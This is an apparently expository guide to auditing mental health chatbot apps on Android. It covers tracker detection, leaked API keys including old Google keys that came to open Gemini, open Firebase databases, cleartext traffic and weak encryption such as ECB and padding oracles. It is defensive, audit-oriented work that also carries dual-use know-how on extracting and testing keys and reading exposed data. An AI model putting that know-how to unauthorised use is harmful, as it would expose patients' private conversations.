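Georgiou and colleagues argue that a privacy policy should cover every dangerous permission an app declares, whether or not the app uses it. They rely on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires companies to tell people why they intend to process personal data. They therefore treat a policy as advance notice of what the app may do. The researchers acknowledge that their reading of the law is partly a view about what it ought to require.

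The argument works well for a developer who plans to add voice journals next month, but less well for Limbic. If the company did not know that it had the permission, it did not intend to record anyone and had no purpose to disclose. If its account is right, the app also never asked users for access, so it could not have used the microphone on any phone with Android 6.0 or later.

The entry is still worth objecting to, because an update could start using the permission without any change to the manifest that might alert an auditor. Intercom's code could ask for the microphone in an app that patients use to talk about their mental health, and the request would appear under Limbic's name. Google tells developers to request as few permissions as possible and to check which ones their SDKs add. Leftover permissions can also reduce the number of people who find an app. If an app declares the camera,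 Google Play may hide it from devices without one, according to Android Developers.

An unused permission is therefore a maintenance fault by the developer, and an auditor has reason to report it. But it is much less serious than recording people without telling them, and a single count of "apps with microphone access" combines the two. Georgiou and colleagues' list of seven apps without a clear use for their permissions could include both kinds. Limbic has explained its entry, but an auditor cannot tell from the manifests which kind the other six are.

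## Finding other companies' tracking code

Limbic's microphone permission came from a customer support SDK. To find out which other companies may receive a health chatbot's data, an auditor can start by checking whose code the app contains.

### How a scanner recognises a tracker

An Android program consists of units called classes. Each class's full name begins with the name of its package, and companies choose distinctive package names so that their code doesn't clash with other code in the same app. These names normally stay readable in the compiled program, so a scanner can list them without decompiling it.

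MobSF compares these names with a list of signatures from Exodus Privacy, a French non-profit. A signature is usually the first part of a package name. The signature for Flurry, an analytics service, is `com.flurry.`, according to Exodus Privacy's *εxodus static analysis*. If any class in the app matches a signature, the scanner reports the tracker.

Suppose that a made-up chatbot, CalmChat, contains these four classes:

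```
com.example.calmchat.ChatScreen
com.example.calmchat.MoodDiary
com.facebook.login.LoginManager
com.flurry.android.FlurryAgent
```

The developer wrote the first two classes. The third matches the signature `com.facebook.login` and the fourth matches `com.flurry.`, so the scanner reports two trackers, Facebook Login and Flurry. The scanner does not examine what the classes do or whether the app ever runs them.

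The method is fast, and anyone with the same file and list will get the same result. But the list has grown from 152 trackers when Exodus Privacy wrote its explanation to 432 in the October 2025 version that Georgiou and colleagues used. A scan with the newer list may therefore find more trackers in an app than an older study did, even if the app has not changed.

### False alarms

Exodus Privacy designed the method to avoid false positives, but matching class names can still produce them. Sky Map, an astronomy app, is on both Google Play and F-Droid, a store for free software. For the F-Droid version, the developer replaced Google's analytics code with empty classes of the same names so that the rest of the program would still work. The scanner still reported Google's analytics. A reply in the forum thread *Sky Map integrating Google Firebase Analytics* explained that the scanner could compare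 class names but could not detect that the classes were dummies.

In other cases the tracking code is present but inactive. When a user complained that Exodus Privacy had found Google trackers in the reference manager Zotero, a developer replied that the app used only Google's crash reporting. According to the thread, *Google trackers in Android app* (2025), Zotero's code never starts Google Analytics, and its manifest disables analytics data collection. The developer thought the crash reporter reused some of the analytics code.

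Tracking code included in an app may not run. For *Privacy Settings of Third-Party Libraries in Android Apps*, Rodriguez, Calandrino and colleagues (2025) tested more than 6,000 popular apps and found the core of Facebook's SDK in 1,693. In 194 of these, about 11%, the SDK did not start when the app opened, though some may start it later, for instance after the user agrees to tracking. For this SDK at least, the presence of the code is a good but imperfect sign that it runs.

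### Missed trackers

The scanner would miss Flurry in CalmChat if renaming changed `com.flurry.android.FlurryAgent` to, say, `a.b.c`. It would also miss an SDK from a new advertising company that Exodus Privacy had not yet added to its list.

Rodriguez and colleagues avoided the renaming problem with LibScout, which compares the structure of classes and methods rather than their names. Its results matched a separate check on the running apps in 97.45% of cases. However, LibScout requires a profile built from a copy of each SDK, which is practical for a study of one company's SDKs but much more work for a list of 432 trackers.

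MobSF may have missed a tracker in one of the chatbots Wairimu and Iwaya studied. It found none in the app, which had over 500,000 installs, although the app's privacy policy names Google Analytics. The tracking code could have been there under another name, or the policy could have been out of date or written to cover the company's website too. The app would not run on the researchers' emulated phone, so they could not check its traffic. In another chatbot, with over ten million installs, they saw names, email addresses and locations going to Braze, a push notification service that the scan had not detected in any of the apps.

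A tracker scan also leaves out companies that receive data for purposes other than tracking. MobSF found four trackers in Rocky, the coaching app. That count excludes Amazon's voice service, which receives the text of each coaching message, because Georgiou and colleagues count AI and cloud services separately. An app with few trackers can therefore still send its most sensitive text to other companies.

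### What the scans found

Wairimu and Iwaya's scan produced 66 tracker detections in 15 of 16 apps. The median app had three trackers, and the app with the fewest installs had 15. Georgiou and colleagues' scan produced 127 detections from 36 distinct trackers, with a median of four per app. Talkie, with 21 trackers, and the wellness apps Aura and Happify, with 11 each, account for a third of the detections in that scan.

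The table shows the seven trackers that Georgiou and colleagues found most often, with the figures for the same trackers in the other study.

| Tracker | What it does | Georgiou and colleagues (25 apps) | Wairimu and Iwaya (16 apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Firebase Analytics | Records how people use the app | 19 | 14 |
| Google Crashlytics | Reports crashes | 18 | 8 |
| AppsFlyer | Works out which advertisement led to an install | 10 | 4 |
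| Facebook Login | Lets people log in with a Facebook account | 9 | 3 |
| Facebook Share | Lets people post from the app to Facebook | 9 | 3 |
| Sentry | Reports crashes and other errors | 8 | 1 |
| Amplitude | Records how people use the app | 7 | 1 |

Google's advertising network, AdMob, was also common in Wairimu and Iwaya's sample, where six apps contained it.

These trackers are common in apps of every kind. Exodus Privacy has found Google Firebase Analytics in 59% of all the apps it has scanned (*Google Firebase Analytics*), compared with 76% and 88% in the two health samples. The comparison is rough because Exodus Privacy scans apps that people submit, and both health samples are small. Still, there is no sign that developers of mental health apps avoid the usual commercial tools. Nine of the 25 apps (36%) contained Facebook's SDK, while Rodriguez and colleagues found the SDK's core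 in 28% of popular apps and in only 15% of those in Google Play's "Medical" category.

### What each type of tracker receives

SDK makers publish lists of the data their code collects, partly to help developers fill in Google Play's Data Safety section. These lists are self-reported and cover what the code collects under its default settings.

Developers use crash reporters to find out why an app stopped working. According to Google's documentation, Crashlytics collects a stack trace (a record of which parts of the program were running), the state of the app, details of the device and an identifier for that installation. Developers can also attach their own log messages and user IDs. BugSnag, another crash reporter, creates a device ID if the developer hasn't supplied a user ID.

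Analytics SDKs collect more about the user's behaviour. Besides screen views and the advertising ID, Google's analytics SDK records purchases and subscriptions by default, including the product's name and price. It also derives an approximate location from the phone's IP address. In a health chatbot, a product's name may reveal a health concern. If CalmChat sold a course called "Living with panic attacks" through the app, the purchase record could include that title.

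According to AppsFlyer's *Fill out Google safety section form*, the company's attribution SDK collects the advertising ID and measures app launches by default. It measures actions inside the app, such as finishing a questionnaire, only if the developer sets this up.

Advertising SDKs display ads in the app. Google's advertising SDK automatically collects and shares data, including the phone's IP address, for advertising, analytics and fraud prevention. Other SDKs handle push notifications. One of these, OneSignal, was in four of the apps Wairimu and Iwaya examined. OneSignal says its Android SDK collects some data for analytics but doesn't share data with data brokers or for targeted advertising.

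Of the 66 detections in Wairimu and Iwaya's study, 22 are for analytics, 18 for advertising, 10 for crash reporting and performance monitoring, six for attribution and four for push notifications. The other six are Facebook's login and sharing features. Roughly a third of the detections concern advertising or attribution, though some products fit more than one type.

Facebook Login is hard to classify because its name suggests a convenience for users. Georgiou and colleagues found Facebook's SDK in nine apps, but only Happify, Rocky and Yana offered a Facebook login when the researchers signed up. The other six were Aura, Clarity, Hapday, Replika, Sensa and Talkie. Their developers may have installed the whole SDK to measure their advertising on Facebook, or removed the login button and left the code behind.

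Rodriguez and colleagues explain that Facebook's login and sharing modules both require a core module, which by default starts when the app does, logs events and collects the advertising ID. Facebook may therefore receive data about people who have never logged in to the chatbot with a Facebook account.

None of these default lists includes the text of conversations. Georgiou and colleagues point out that Meta, AppsFlyer, Amplitude and Sentry also prohibit or restrict sending health information through their services. It is less clear whether those terms cover a record that someone opened a therapy app.

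### How an advertising ID can reveal an interest in therapy

Suppose that one advertising company has code in both CalmChat and a shopping app. It might receive these records:

| Advertising ID | App | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7f3a… | Shopping app | Looked at running shoes |
| 7f3a… | CalmChat | Opened at 11.40 pm |
| 7f3a… | CalmChat | Opened at 2.15 am |

Because the ID matches, the company can infer that the person who looked at running shoes is probably also seeking mental health support and was awake in the middle of the night. The inference could be wrong, since the person might be a student trying out the app, but advertisers can use it without being certain.

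There is good evidence that apps make the advertising ID available. When Rodriguez and colleagues ran the apps that contained the core of Facebook's SDK, collection of the ID was on in 83% and off in only 7%. The rest would not run properly. Evidence of transmission is more limited. The researchers traced personal data from Facebook's SDKs in 518 of the 3,245 apps that contained at least one of them. The test probably missed some transmissions because it ran each app for only five minutes, with random taps during the last three.

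There is also evidence that advertising companies sort people by health interests. Georgiou and colleagues cite a 2021 study by González Cabañas and colleagues, which found that Facebook had given users advertising labels such as "suicide prevention" and "oncology" based on their behaviour. Neither study traced these labels to data from a particular therapy app.

Resetting the advertising ID breaks the link unless the company can recognise the user in another way, such as through a Facebook login. Developers can prevent the collection altogether by removing a permission called `AD_ID` from the app, according to AppsFlyer's instructions, so auditors can also check the manifest for this permission. Android classes it as a normal permission, so a study that extracts only dangerous permissions, as Georgiou and colleagues' did, will miss it.

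### Data brokers

Data brokers collect information about people from many sources and sell it. In a 2023 report from Duke University, Kim found 11 brokers willing to sell data on the mental health of Americans, including people with depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. Prices were as low as $0.06 per record for large orders, and some brokers also offered names, home addresses and incomes.

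Georgiou and colleagues cite these findings and argue that Facebook, AppsFlyer and Amplitude supply data to the same data economy that brokers draw on. The concern is reasonable because Kim's report shows that a market for this kind of data exists. But the report doesn't show that the brokers' records came from chatbots, and Georgiou and colleagues did not follow any data from an app to a broker. Researchers could test the connection by using a chatbot under an invented identity and checking whether brokers later offered that identity's details, but this would be hard to check if the brokers sold data only in large batches.

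### Trackers and recipients

Exodus Privacy lists Facebook Login and Facebook Share as two trackers because they have different package names. Both can send data to the same company, so together they add only one to the number of companies that may receive a user's data.

Georgiou and colleagues' 127 detections include some companies more than once per app. Facebook Login and Facebook Share were both detected in the same nine apps, so counting Facebook once per app would remove at least nine detections. Google owns both Firebase Analytics and Crashlytics. One was detected in 19 of the 25 apps and the other in 18, so at least 12 apps contain both. Counting these two tools once per app as well would lower the total to 106 or fewer.

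The effect is larger in Wairimu and Iwaya's study, where Google accounts for 28 of the 66 detections and Facebook for nine. The researchers found 26 differently named trackers, but counting Google and Facebook as one recipient each leaves 21. One of the 21, OpenTelemetry, is an open-source toolkit that sends data wherever the developer chooses, so its name doesn't identify a recipient.

A tracker count can rank apps in the wrong order. An app with Facebook Login, Facebook Share, Firebase Analytics and Crashlytics has four trackers from two companies. An app with AppsFlyer and the advertising networks InMobi and Mintegral has three trackers, but they belong to three companies, all in the advertising business.

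The tracker count can also be lower than the number of companies that receive data. Talkie contacts Fyber and BidMachine, which run exchanges where advertisers bid for space in apps. An exchange may pass details of the phone to many bidders, even if they have no code in the app. A useful audit would therefore give the number of companies and the purpose of each SDK alongside the tracker count, and identify any SDKs that belong to an exchange.

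### The case for crash reporting

Developers who use only a crash reporter often object to the word "tracker". Zotero's developer called Crashlytics the standard crash reporter for Android, comparable to Apple's on iPhones, and saw no reason to think that Google used the reports for advertising. The user who had raised the question replied that Google was unlikely to offer any product without gaining something from the data.

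The developer's argument is stronger under the default settings. The data that Google lists for Crashlytics doesn't include the advertising ID. Google also says it shares Firebase data only with companies that help it run the service, or with others on the developer's instructions. Crash reports also clearly benefit users of a health chatbot, who may lose a conversation or be unable to open a breathing exercise if the app fails.

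But crash reports can contain more than the defaults. If an app also includes Google's analytics SDK, Crashlytics can use its record of what the user did just before the crash. The developer's own log messages are a greater risk in a chatbot. Suppose that CalmChat fails to send a message and its developer has written code to log the error together with the text:

`Could not send: "I have been having panic attacks"`

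If the developer attaches this log to the crash report, the crash-reporting company receives part of the conversation. Sentry warns that log messages may contain data from the app and that its data collection settings don't filter them, so developers have to add their own filter. By contrast, Sentry's session replay feature, which reconstructs what happened on the screen, masks all text by default.

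A count of advertising trackers can reasonably leave out crash reporters, but the audit should include them. An auditor can search the decompiled code for places where the app attaches logs to crash reports or calls `setUserId`, which links the reports to a particular user. The search may show that the app passes a chat message to the crash reporter, which would expose more about the user than an advertising ID does.

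## Finding exposed keys and open databases

A health chatbot usually relies on several online services, such as a database, a language model and a voice generator. These services typically require a key, a string of characters that identifies the account making a request. If the developer puts the key in the app, it ships with every copy, and anyone who opens the APK can read it. Some keys are harmless if exposed, but others would let a stranger read users' conversations, so an auditor who finds a key has to work out what it gives access to.

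### Why developers leave keys in apps

Suppose CalmChat's developer wants the app to send messages directly to an AI provider. The provider answers only requests that include the developer's key, so the developer writes the key into the app's code. Keeping the key on a server would be safer, but the developer would have to build and pay for one that forwards every message.

Other keys end up in apps by accident. In *Leaky Apps*, Schmidt, Schrittwieser and Weippl (2025) searched the Android and iPhone versions of 10,331 apps for working keys and passwords. Schmidt describes one translation app in *Hidden Dangers* (2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study. The app contained an internal document listing online services and their credentials. In other apps, the researchers found keys in test code, build scripts and a block of code that the developer had disabled. Thirteen keys gave access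 to collections of source code, including 2,440 private ones. Some developers had used these keys to automate their builds and then left them in the app.

### How scanners recognise a key

Many companies give their keys a fixed form. Google's standard keys begin with `AIza`, for example, and some keys from the payment company Square begin with `sq0idp-`. A scanner can search all the text in an app for such patterns. *How far are app secrets from being stolen?* (2025) reports 3,711 distinct exploitable secrets, collected automatically from Android apps.

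Schmidt extracted the readable text from each app's compiled files and searched it with TruffleHog, a free scanner designed for source code. This approach also covers files that the app never uses and code written for cross-platform frameworks. About one in eight of the working credentials was in JavaScript files.

Passwords and some keys have no fixed form, so scanners may also look for strings that seem random. A common measure is Shannon entropy, the average number of bits of information per character:

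H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the fraction of the string's characters that are c. The string `panicattackdiary` has 16 characters, but "a" appears four times and three other letters appear twice, so its entropy is about 3.1 bits. The invented key `q7Zt2XvB9mLw4RkD` has 16 different characters and an entropy of 4 bits, the maximum for its length. A scanner that flags 16-character strings with entropy above 3.5 bits would flag only the key.

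Pattern matching and entropy checks both produce false alarms. A file's hash looks as random as a key, and part of it may happen to match the pattern of a company's keys. Entropy checks also miss weak passwords, such as `calmchat2024`, because they resemble ordinary text.

Scans can produce a great many false alarms. TruffleHog found 26,380 possible credentials in the apps that Schmidt and colleagues studied. They discarded files with 15 or more matches of the same type, which were usually not credentials, and this left 10,164. They then tested each candidate with one request to the service concerned, and only 416 (4%) worked. Some of the others may have been real keys that their developers had since revoked.

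### What a key gives access to

| Type | Example | What a stranger could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Public identifier | The name of a Google Cloud project or the address of a database | Find the service, but not get past its access rules |
| Restricted key | A Google key that works only for maps | Use the map service, perhaps at the developer's expense |
| Credential that opens data | A private key to the cloud account that stores conversations | Read the data, and possibly change or delete it |

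An auditor often cannot tell a key's type from its text. The developer sets the key's restrictions in an online account, so two Google keys that look alike may allow very different uses.

A leaked language model key doesn't necessarily expose users' conversations. In a typical setup, a stranger with a chatbot's OpenAI key could send new requests at the developer's expense but could not read users' earlier messages, according to TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data*.

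### What the large scans found

TechRadar's article describes a scan by Cybernews, a security news site. The researchers identified 38,630 apps that advertised AI features among 1.8 million apps on Google Play. They found at least one hardcoded secret in 72% of these AI apps, and 197,092 secrets in total.

More than 81% of these secrets related to Google Cloud. They included project names, database addresses and storage addresses as well as keys. An app that uses Google's cloud services normally contains several of these items, even if its developer has set everything up correctly. The 72% figure therefore partly measures how many AI apps use Google's services, and is weak evidence of how many put their users' data at risk.

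TechRadar also reports an average of 5.1 secrets per affected app, but this appears to be the average for all the apps in the scan (197,092 secrets divided by 38,630 apps). The average for affected apps would be about seven.

The same scan also found stronger evidence of actual exposure. Of 26,424 Google Cloud addresses, about two thirds led to services that no longer existed. Most of the remaining storage areas required a login, but hundreds did not, and these may have exposed more than 200 million files. The researchers also found 285 databases without any access controls, or one for every 136 apps. Of these databases, 42% had tables labelled as a "proof of concept", a sign that someone had already accessed them without authorization.

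Schmidt and colleagues reported much lower figures because they counted only credentials that worked. They found at least one in 1.9% of the Android apps and 2.8% of the iPhone apps. Their sample also covered apps of all kinds, so the comparison with AI apps is rough. The true rates are probably higher, since the scan could not find encrypted keys or keys that an app downloads while running.

Even a working credential may pose little risk to users. Fifty-three of the 416 only let an app post messages to a company's channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. The 14 working OpenAI keys that Schmidt reports are more relevant to chatbots. Thirteen were in iPhone apps and one was in an Android app, so an audit of a chatbot's Android version could miss a key exposed in the iPhone version.

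Neither scan gives separate results for health chatbots. Wairimu and Iwaya's sample and Georgiou and colleagues' sample are too small to fill this gap.

### How harmless Google keys came to open Gemini

A key can become more powerful without any change to the app that contains it. For more than ten years, Google told developers that they could safely publish the keys for services such as Maps. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, explains how this advice became dangerous after Google introduced its Gemini language models:

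1. A developer creates a key for Google Maps and puts it in a website or app.
2. Later, a colleague turns on access to Gemini in the same Google Cloud project.
3. Unless the developer has restricted the old key to other services, Gemini now accepts it. Google does not warn the developer.

Anyone who had copied the key could then use Gemini at the developer's expense and read files the developer had uploaded to it. Suppose CalmChat uploaded its users' voice journals to Gemini for transcription. A stranger with the app's Maps key might have been able to open the recordings while they were in Gemini's storage.

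Truffle Security, Leon's employer and the maker of TruffleHog, found 2,863 such keys on public web pages. *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI* describes a scan of the 10,000 most-installed Android apps by the security company CloudSEK. According to SecurityWeek's *Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini Endpoints to Unauthorized Access*, 22 of those apps contained a total of 32 keys that gave access to Gemini.

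As SecurityWeek explains, a key exposes the developer's own Gemini files, which contain users' data only if the app uploads it. The 22 apps' combined total of more than 500 million users is therefore not the number of people whose data was at risk.

Google at first told Truffle Security that its system was working as intended, but in December 2025 it reclassified the problem as a bug. On 19 June 2026, Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted keys, as Google announced to developers. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes a plan for Gemini to reject all standard keys in September. A new type of key that works only with Gemini by default replaces them.

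An auditor therefore needs to know when a key was tested as well as what it looks like. Without any update to the app, an unrestricted Maps key could have been harmless in 2023, worked for Gemini in early 2026 and stopped working for it by July.

The change doesn't protect developers who deliberately put a new Gemini key in an app. Google warns against this in its documentation because users can extract the key.

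### Rocky's permanent Amazon key

Georgiou and colleagues found a permanent Amazon key in the coaching app Rocky, which uses it to sign requests to Amazon's voice service. Amazon's permanent and temporary keys begin with different letters, so an auditor can tell which kind a key is without using it.

The key must at least allow the app to generate speech, so a stranger could probably use it to run up charges for the developer. The stored recordings pose a greater risk because their file names contain the spoken sentences. If the key also allowed someone to list those files, which the researchers did not test, the names alone would reveal what the coach had told users.

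Users could not have learned about this arrangement from Rocky's privacy policy, which refers to "AI coaching" but does not mention Amazon or speech generation.

MobSF's overall security score did not indicate a problem either. Rocky scored 56, tied for the highest of the 25 apps, so an auditor who ranked the apps by score would have put it among the safest. The score is a weighted count of the scanner's findings, and Georgiou and colleagues declined to treat it as a measure of security.

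The researchers report such a key only in Rocky, but they may have missed keys in the other 24 apps. They used MobSF mainly to find trackers and check manifests, and they could read the traffic of only eight apps.

Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes a similar case, an unnamed productivity chatbot that contained an OpenAI key and a private key to a Google Cloud project called "invoice_maker". Oversecured says the private key leads to the developer's billing data. It suggests the key could also expose conversations, but only if the developer keeps them in the same project, which Oversecured did not establish.

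Oversecured's report has stronger evidence about conversations in a different app, an AI companion with several voices. A malicious app on the same phone could insert code into the companion's chat window to read the conversation or add false messages. However, an attacker would first have to get that malicious app onto the user's phone, whereas extracting a key requires only a copy of the APK. Oversecured named neither app, so outsiders cannot easily check either finding.

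### Databases that anyone can read

Many developers store their users' data in Firebase, Google's ready-made backend for apps. The app can communicate with a Firebase database directly, so it has to contain the database's address. Because the address is not secret, the developer protects the data with security rules on Google's servers, which might allow each user to read only their own conversations. If the rules don't restrict reading, anyone who has the address can read all of the data.

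Wairimu and Iwaya found three health chatbots with databases that anyone could read without logging in. One of the apps had over a million installs. Another had about 5,000, and its database held prompts, the chatbot's replies, device information, and keys to other services. Searching the APK might not have revealed those keys.

The database was open, but the researchers could not determine whether the prompts and replies in it came from real users or from the developer's tests, so the finding does not show that patients' messages were exposed.

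An exposure of real conversations from Chat & Ask AI came to light in early 2026. The app is a general chatbot that lets people choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it claims more than 50 million users. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, a security researcher called Harry gained access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. The total is Harry's own count, and he analysed a sample of about a million messages. The messages included questions about suicide and requests for help with suicide notes.

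These messages were exposed in a database run by the app's developer, Codeway, not leaked by the AI providers. The database contained users' complete chat histories with timestamps. The exposure also affected users of Codeway's other apps. Codeway fixed the problem in all of its apps within hours of hearing about it, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026).

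The two accounts describe the fault differently. Malwarebytes refers to security rules that let anyone read the data without logging in. 404 Media says that anyone could easily become an "authenticated" user and then reach the stored data. If 404 Media is right, the database might have blocked visitors who had not logged in but shown everyone's messages to those who had. An auditor who tested it only without logging in would then have wrongly concluded that the conversations were safe.

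Estimates of how common such faults are vary widely. Harry reportedly found them in 103 of 200 iPhone apps, while Cybernews found 285 open databases among 38,630 Android apps. The choice of apps and the definition of the fault probably explain much of the difference. For example, Harry's results include exposed files, but the Cybernews figure covers only databases with no access controls.

### "Static" tests that contact a server

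Wairimu and Iwaya list the three open databases among their static analysis results, but an app's files cannot show that a database is open. The APK contains the same database address whether the security rules are strict or missing. Either the researchers or their scanner, MobSF, must have sent each database a request and received data in reply.

Another of their static results depended on a server. Developers can publish a file on their website to confirm that the website and the app belong together, which lets links to the website open in the app. For one chatbot, the scan reported that this file was missing or wrongly set up, which the scanner had to check on the website itself.

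The request to the website is harmless because the file is public, but a request to a database may return patients' messages. Wairimu and Iwaya say that they exploited no vulnerabilities, but they describe the prompts and replies in one database, so they must have seen some of its contents. An auditor with ethical approval only to examine files could breach that approval by starting a scan.

Running the scanner on a computer without an internet connection avoids this problem. The auditor should then describe any databases as untested, because a scan that sends no requests cannot determine whether a database is open.

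Auditors who do send requests can limit what they learn. Schmidt chose requests that would not change any data and kept only the status codes and error messages needed to judge whether a key worked. Auditors could use the same approach to establish that a database accepts requests from strangers, without keeping anyone's conversations.

### Keeping keys off the phone

The standard solution is to keep permanent keys on the developer's server. A CalmChat user would log in and send a message to that server, which would check who the user was, add the key and forward the message to the AI provider. The APK would contain the server's address but not the key. The developer could also limit how many messages each user can send, so that a stranger could not run up a large bill.

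Some apps have a good reason to contact a service directly, for instance to play speech with less delay. The backend can then give the phone a temporary credential that allows only this task and expires after a few minutes. A user could still extract it, but it would soon stop working. Georgiou and colleagues recommended this approach to Rocky's developer.

A database with open rules is exposed even if the developer keeps keys on the backend. The developer has to write rules that give each person access only to their own records, and test them both with two ordinary accounts and without logging in. The Chat & Ask AI case suggests that requiring an account offers little protection if anyone can create one and read everything.

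If an app has been released with a key in it, removing the key from the next version is not enough, because people can still get the old APK. Schmidt and colleagues compared apps from 2023 with their 2024 versions and found 95 credentials that developers had removed but that still worked. One was from Viber, a messaging app with over a billion installs. The count leaves out keys that developers had properly revoked, so it can't show how common this mistake is.

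Schmidt suggests that some developers leave old keys active because revoking them would break the app for people who haven't updated it. An auditor can check whether a key has been removed from the latest APK, but to find out whether the old key still works, they have to confirm it with the developer or send a request to the service.

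## Checking how the app stores and transmits data

A developer can keep every key on a server and still leave conversations exposed on the phone or on their way to that server. Scanners such as MobSF check for these weaknesses by reading the app's settings and searching its decompiled code for instructions that often make data insecure. MobSF labels each match "high", "warning" or "good". The label describes a type of mistake in general, so the auditor still has to work out what an attacker could get from this particular app and what the attacker would need to do first.

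### Unencrypted traffic

Suppose CalmChat sends messages to its server over HTTP instead of the encrypted HTTPS. Anyone who can see the traffic, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi network, can read a message such as "I have been having panic attacks". They may also be able to change the chatbot's reply. Android Developers' *Cleartext communications* warns that attackers can modify unencrypted traffic as well as intercept it.

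In apps built for Android 9 or later, the common networking libraries refuse unencrypted connections by default, though others, such as Ktor, may not. A developer can lift the restriction for every address with one setting in the manifest:

`android:usesCleartextTraffic="true"`

The developer can also use a network security configuration, a separate file that allows unencrypted traffic only to particular addresses. According to OWASP's *Android Network Communication*, this file can also control which certificates the app trusts.

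Wairimu and Iwaya report that 25% of the 16 chatbots they studied, or four apps, allowed unencrypted traffic. Their table of manifest problems lists only two, App8 and App16. The total reaches four if it includes App1 and App9, which they flagged for their network configuration files.

App1, which has more than ten million installs, mainly exempts 10.0.2.2, 10.0.3.2 and 127.0.0.1. Developers use the first two addresses to reach their own computer from a simulated phone, and 127.0.0.1 refers to the device itself. App9's exemptions are similar. Both developers should remove these entries from their released apps, but an attacker is unlikely to gain anything from them.

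App8, by contrast, exempts its own server and an address owned by Amazon. If any part of the app contacts that server over HTTP, users' health information could travel unencrypted. The setting doesn't show that this happens, and the researchers saw the apps use HTTPS when they ran them. App8 and App16 (12.5% of the sample) are the only apps with a setting that could plausibly expose users' data.

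Developers can fix the problem by using HTTPS everywhere and deleting the exemptions. Google plans to replace the manifest setting with configuration files, according to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*. The setting no longer works without such a file in apps built for Android 17, as SecurityWeek reported when the first test version came out. But versions before Android 7.0 can't read the file, so Google tells developers who support them to keep the manifest setting too. An auditor who reads only the manifest may therefore think an app allows unencrypted traffic everywhere when its configuration file allows it for only one address.

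HTTPS also fails to protect users if the app doesn't check the server's certificate, which proves the server's identity. *Your Doctor is Spying on You*, the 2025 audit of 272 healthcare apps, found 22 that were set to trust any certificate. An attacker who controlled the Wi-Fi network could give such an app a fake certificate, read the messages and pass them on to the real server.

The same audit found 42 apps (15%) that allowed unencrypted traffic. Its discussion says these apps "transmitted" health information unencrypted, but the audit examined only the apps' files, so it could not have observed any transmission.

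### Old versions of Android

The manifest also sets the oldest version of Android on which an app will run. Ten of Wairimu and Iwaya's 16 apps (62.5%) can run on Android 7.0 or earlier, versions that no longer receive security updates. One of them, App4, has over a million installs and can run on Android 4.1, which dates from 2012. In the larger audit, 181 of the 272 apps (67%) could run on outdated versions.

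An attacker can exploit this only if a user's phone runs an old version of Android and the attacker has a working attack on that version, perhaps delivered through a malicious app. The weakness is in the phone, so the attack might also expose data from many other apps. Auditors can't tell from an APK how many of the app's users have such phones.

A developer can raise the minimum version, but this shuts out people who can't afford a newer phone. For a mental health app, it may be better to warn those users and store less data on their phones.

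Some other findings also matter mainly on old phones. The larger audit found 134 apps (49.3%) vulnerable to Janus, a flaw that Google fixed in 2017. It let an attacker add code to an app without invalidating its signature, although the attacker still had to persuade someone to install the altered copy. The paper's abstract describes these same apps as using "deprecated SHA-1 encryption". SHA-1 is a hash function, not encryption, and according to the results section, only 58 apps had certificates that relied on it.

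### Remote debugging of embedded web pages

Many apps display some of their screens as web pages in a component called a WebView. During development, programmers can turn on remote debugging, which lets a connected computer inspect and change these pages. If CalmChat's chat window is a web page and its developer leaves debugging on, someone who connected a computer to the phone could read the conversation.

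That person would normally need the unlocked phone, and would have to turn on Android's debugging mode and approve the computer. Anyone with this much access could usually just open the app and read the chat.

Wairimu and Iwaya report that 43.7% of the apps had remote debugging, which corresponds to seven of 16. However, their table appears to list only six (App2, App7, App9, App13, App15 and App16), which would be 37.5%.

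Developers can fix the weakness by turning on debugging only in test versions. They also need to check their SDKs. App13's developer told the researchers that the problem came from an outdated SDK, which it planned to remove.

### Weak encryption

Apps that encrypt data usually use a cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. The mode determines how the cipher handles a text longer than one block. In ECB, the simplest mode, the app encrypts each block separately:

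Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is a block of the original text, E is encryption with the app's key, and Cᵢ is the result. Identical blocks of text always give identical results. Suppose CalmChat encrypts each day's mood this way:

| Day | Entry | Stored as |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | mood: very low | 9c41… |
| Tuesday | mood: very low | 9c41… |
| Wednesday | mood: good | e07b… |

Someone who copies the file can't read the entries, but can see that the user felt the same on Monday and Tuesday. If they find out how the user felt on Monday, they can pick out all the other days with the same entry.

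CBC mode hides these repetitions by combining each block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it:

Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

The symbol ⊕ means combining the two blocks bit by bit. The first block has no predecessor, so the app combines it with an initialisation vector, a value that should be unpredictable. If the app used a new vector for each entry, Monday's and Tuesday's entries would look unrelated.

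CBC doesn't detect changes to the encrypted data, which can make it vulnerable to a padding oracle attack. The attacker alters the data, sends it to a system that holds the key and observes whether the system reports an error in the padding, the filler at the end of the last block. With up to 256 attempts per byte, the attacker can work out the text without the key.

This attack requires a copy of the encrypted data and a system that will answer thousands of requests. A server that decrypts messages might answer them, but a diary file that never leaves the phone normally gives an attacker nothing to query. Wairimu and Iwaya found CBC with the vulnerable type of padding in five apps and ECB in two. They did not establish what the apps encrypted with either mode, so the code needs a closer look. The usual fix is an authenticated mode such as GCM, which detects alterations.

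Even a good encryption mode doesn't protect data if an attacker can guess the key. Ticong reports that several apps in Oversecured's scan used `java.util.Random` to generate login tokens or encryption-related values. Someone who sees a few of this generator's numbers can calculate the next ones. It is fine for tasks that don't involve security, such as choosing a breathing exercise, but developers should use Android's `SecureRandom` for keys.

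A scanner may not be able to tell these uses apart, so someone has to read the code. *On the privacy of mental health apps* (Iwaya, Babar and colleagues, 2022) did this for 27 popular apps. The study predates most chatbots built on large language models. After checking MobSF's warnings by hand, the researchers found insecure random number generators in 15 apps and badly chosen initialisation vectors in 12. One app used a fixed piece of text as its vector, so two entries that begin with the same 16 bytes will also begin the same way when encrypted, which is part of the problem with ECB.

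### Files on the phone

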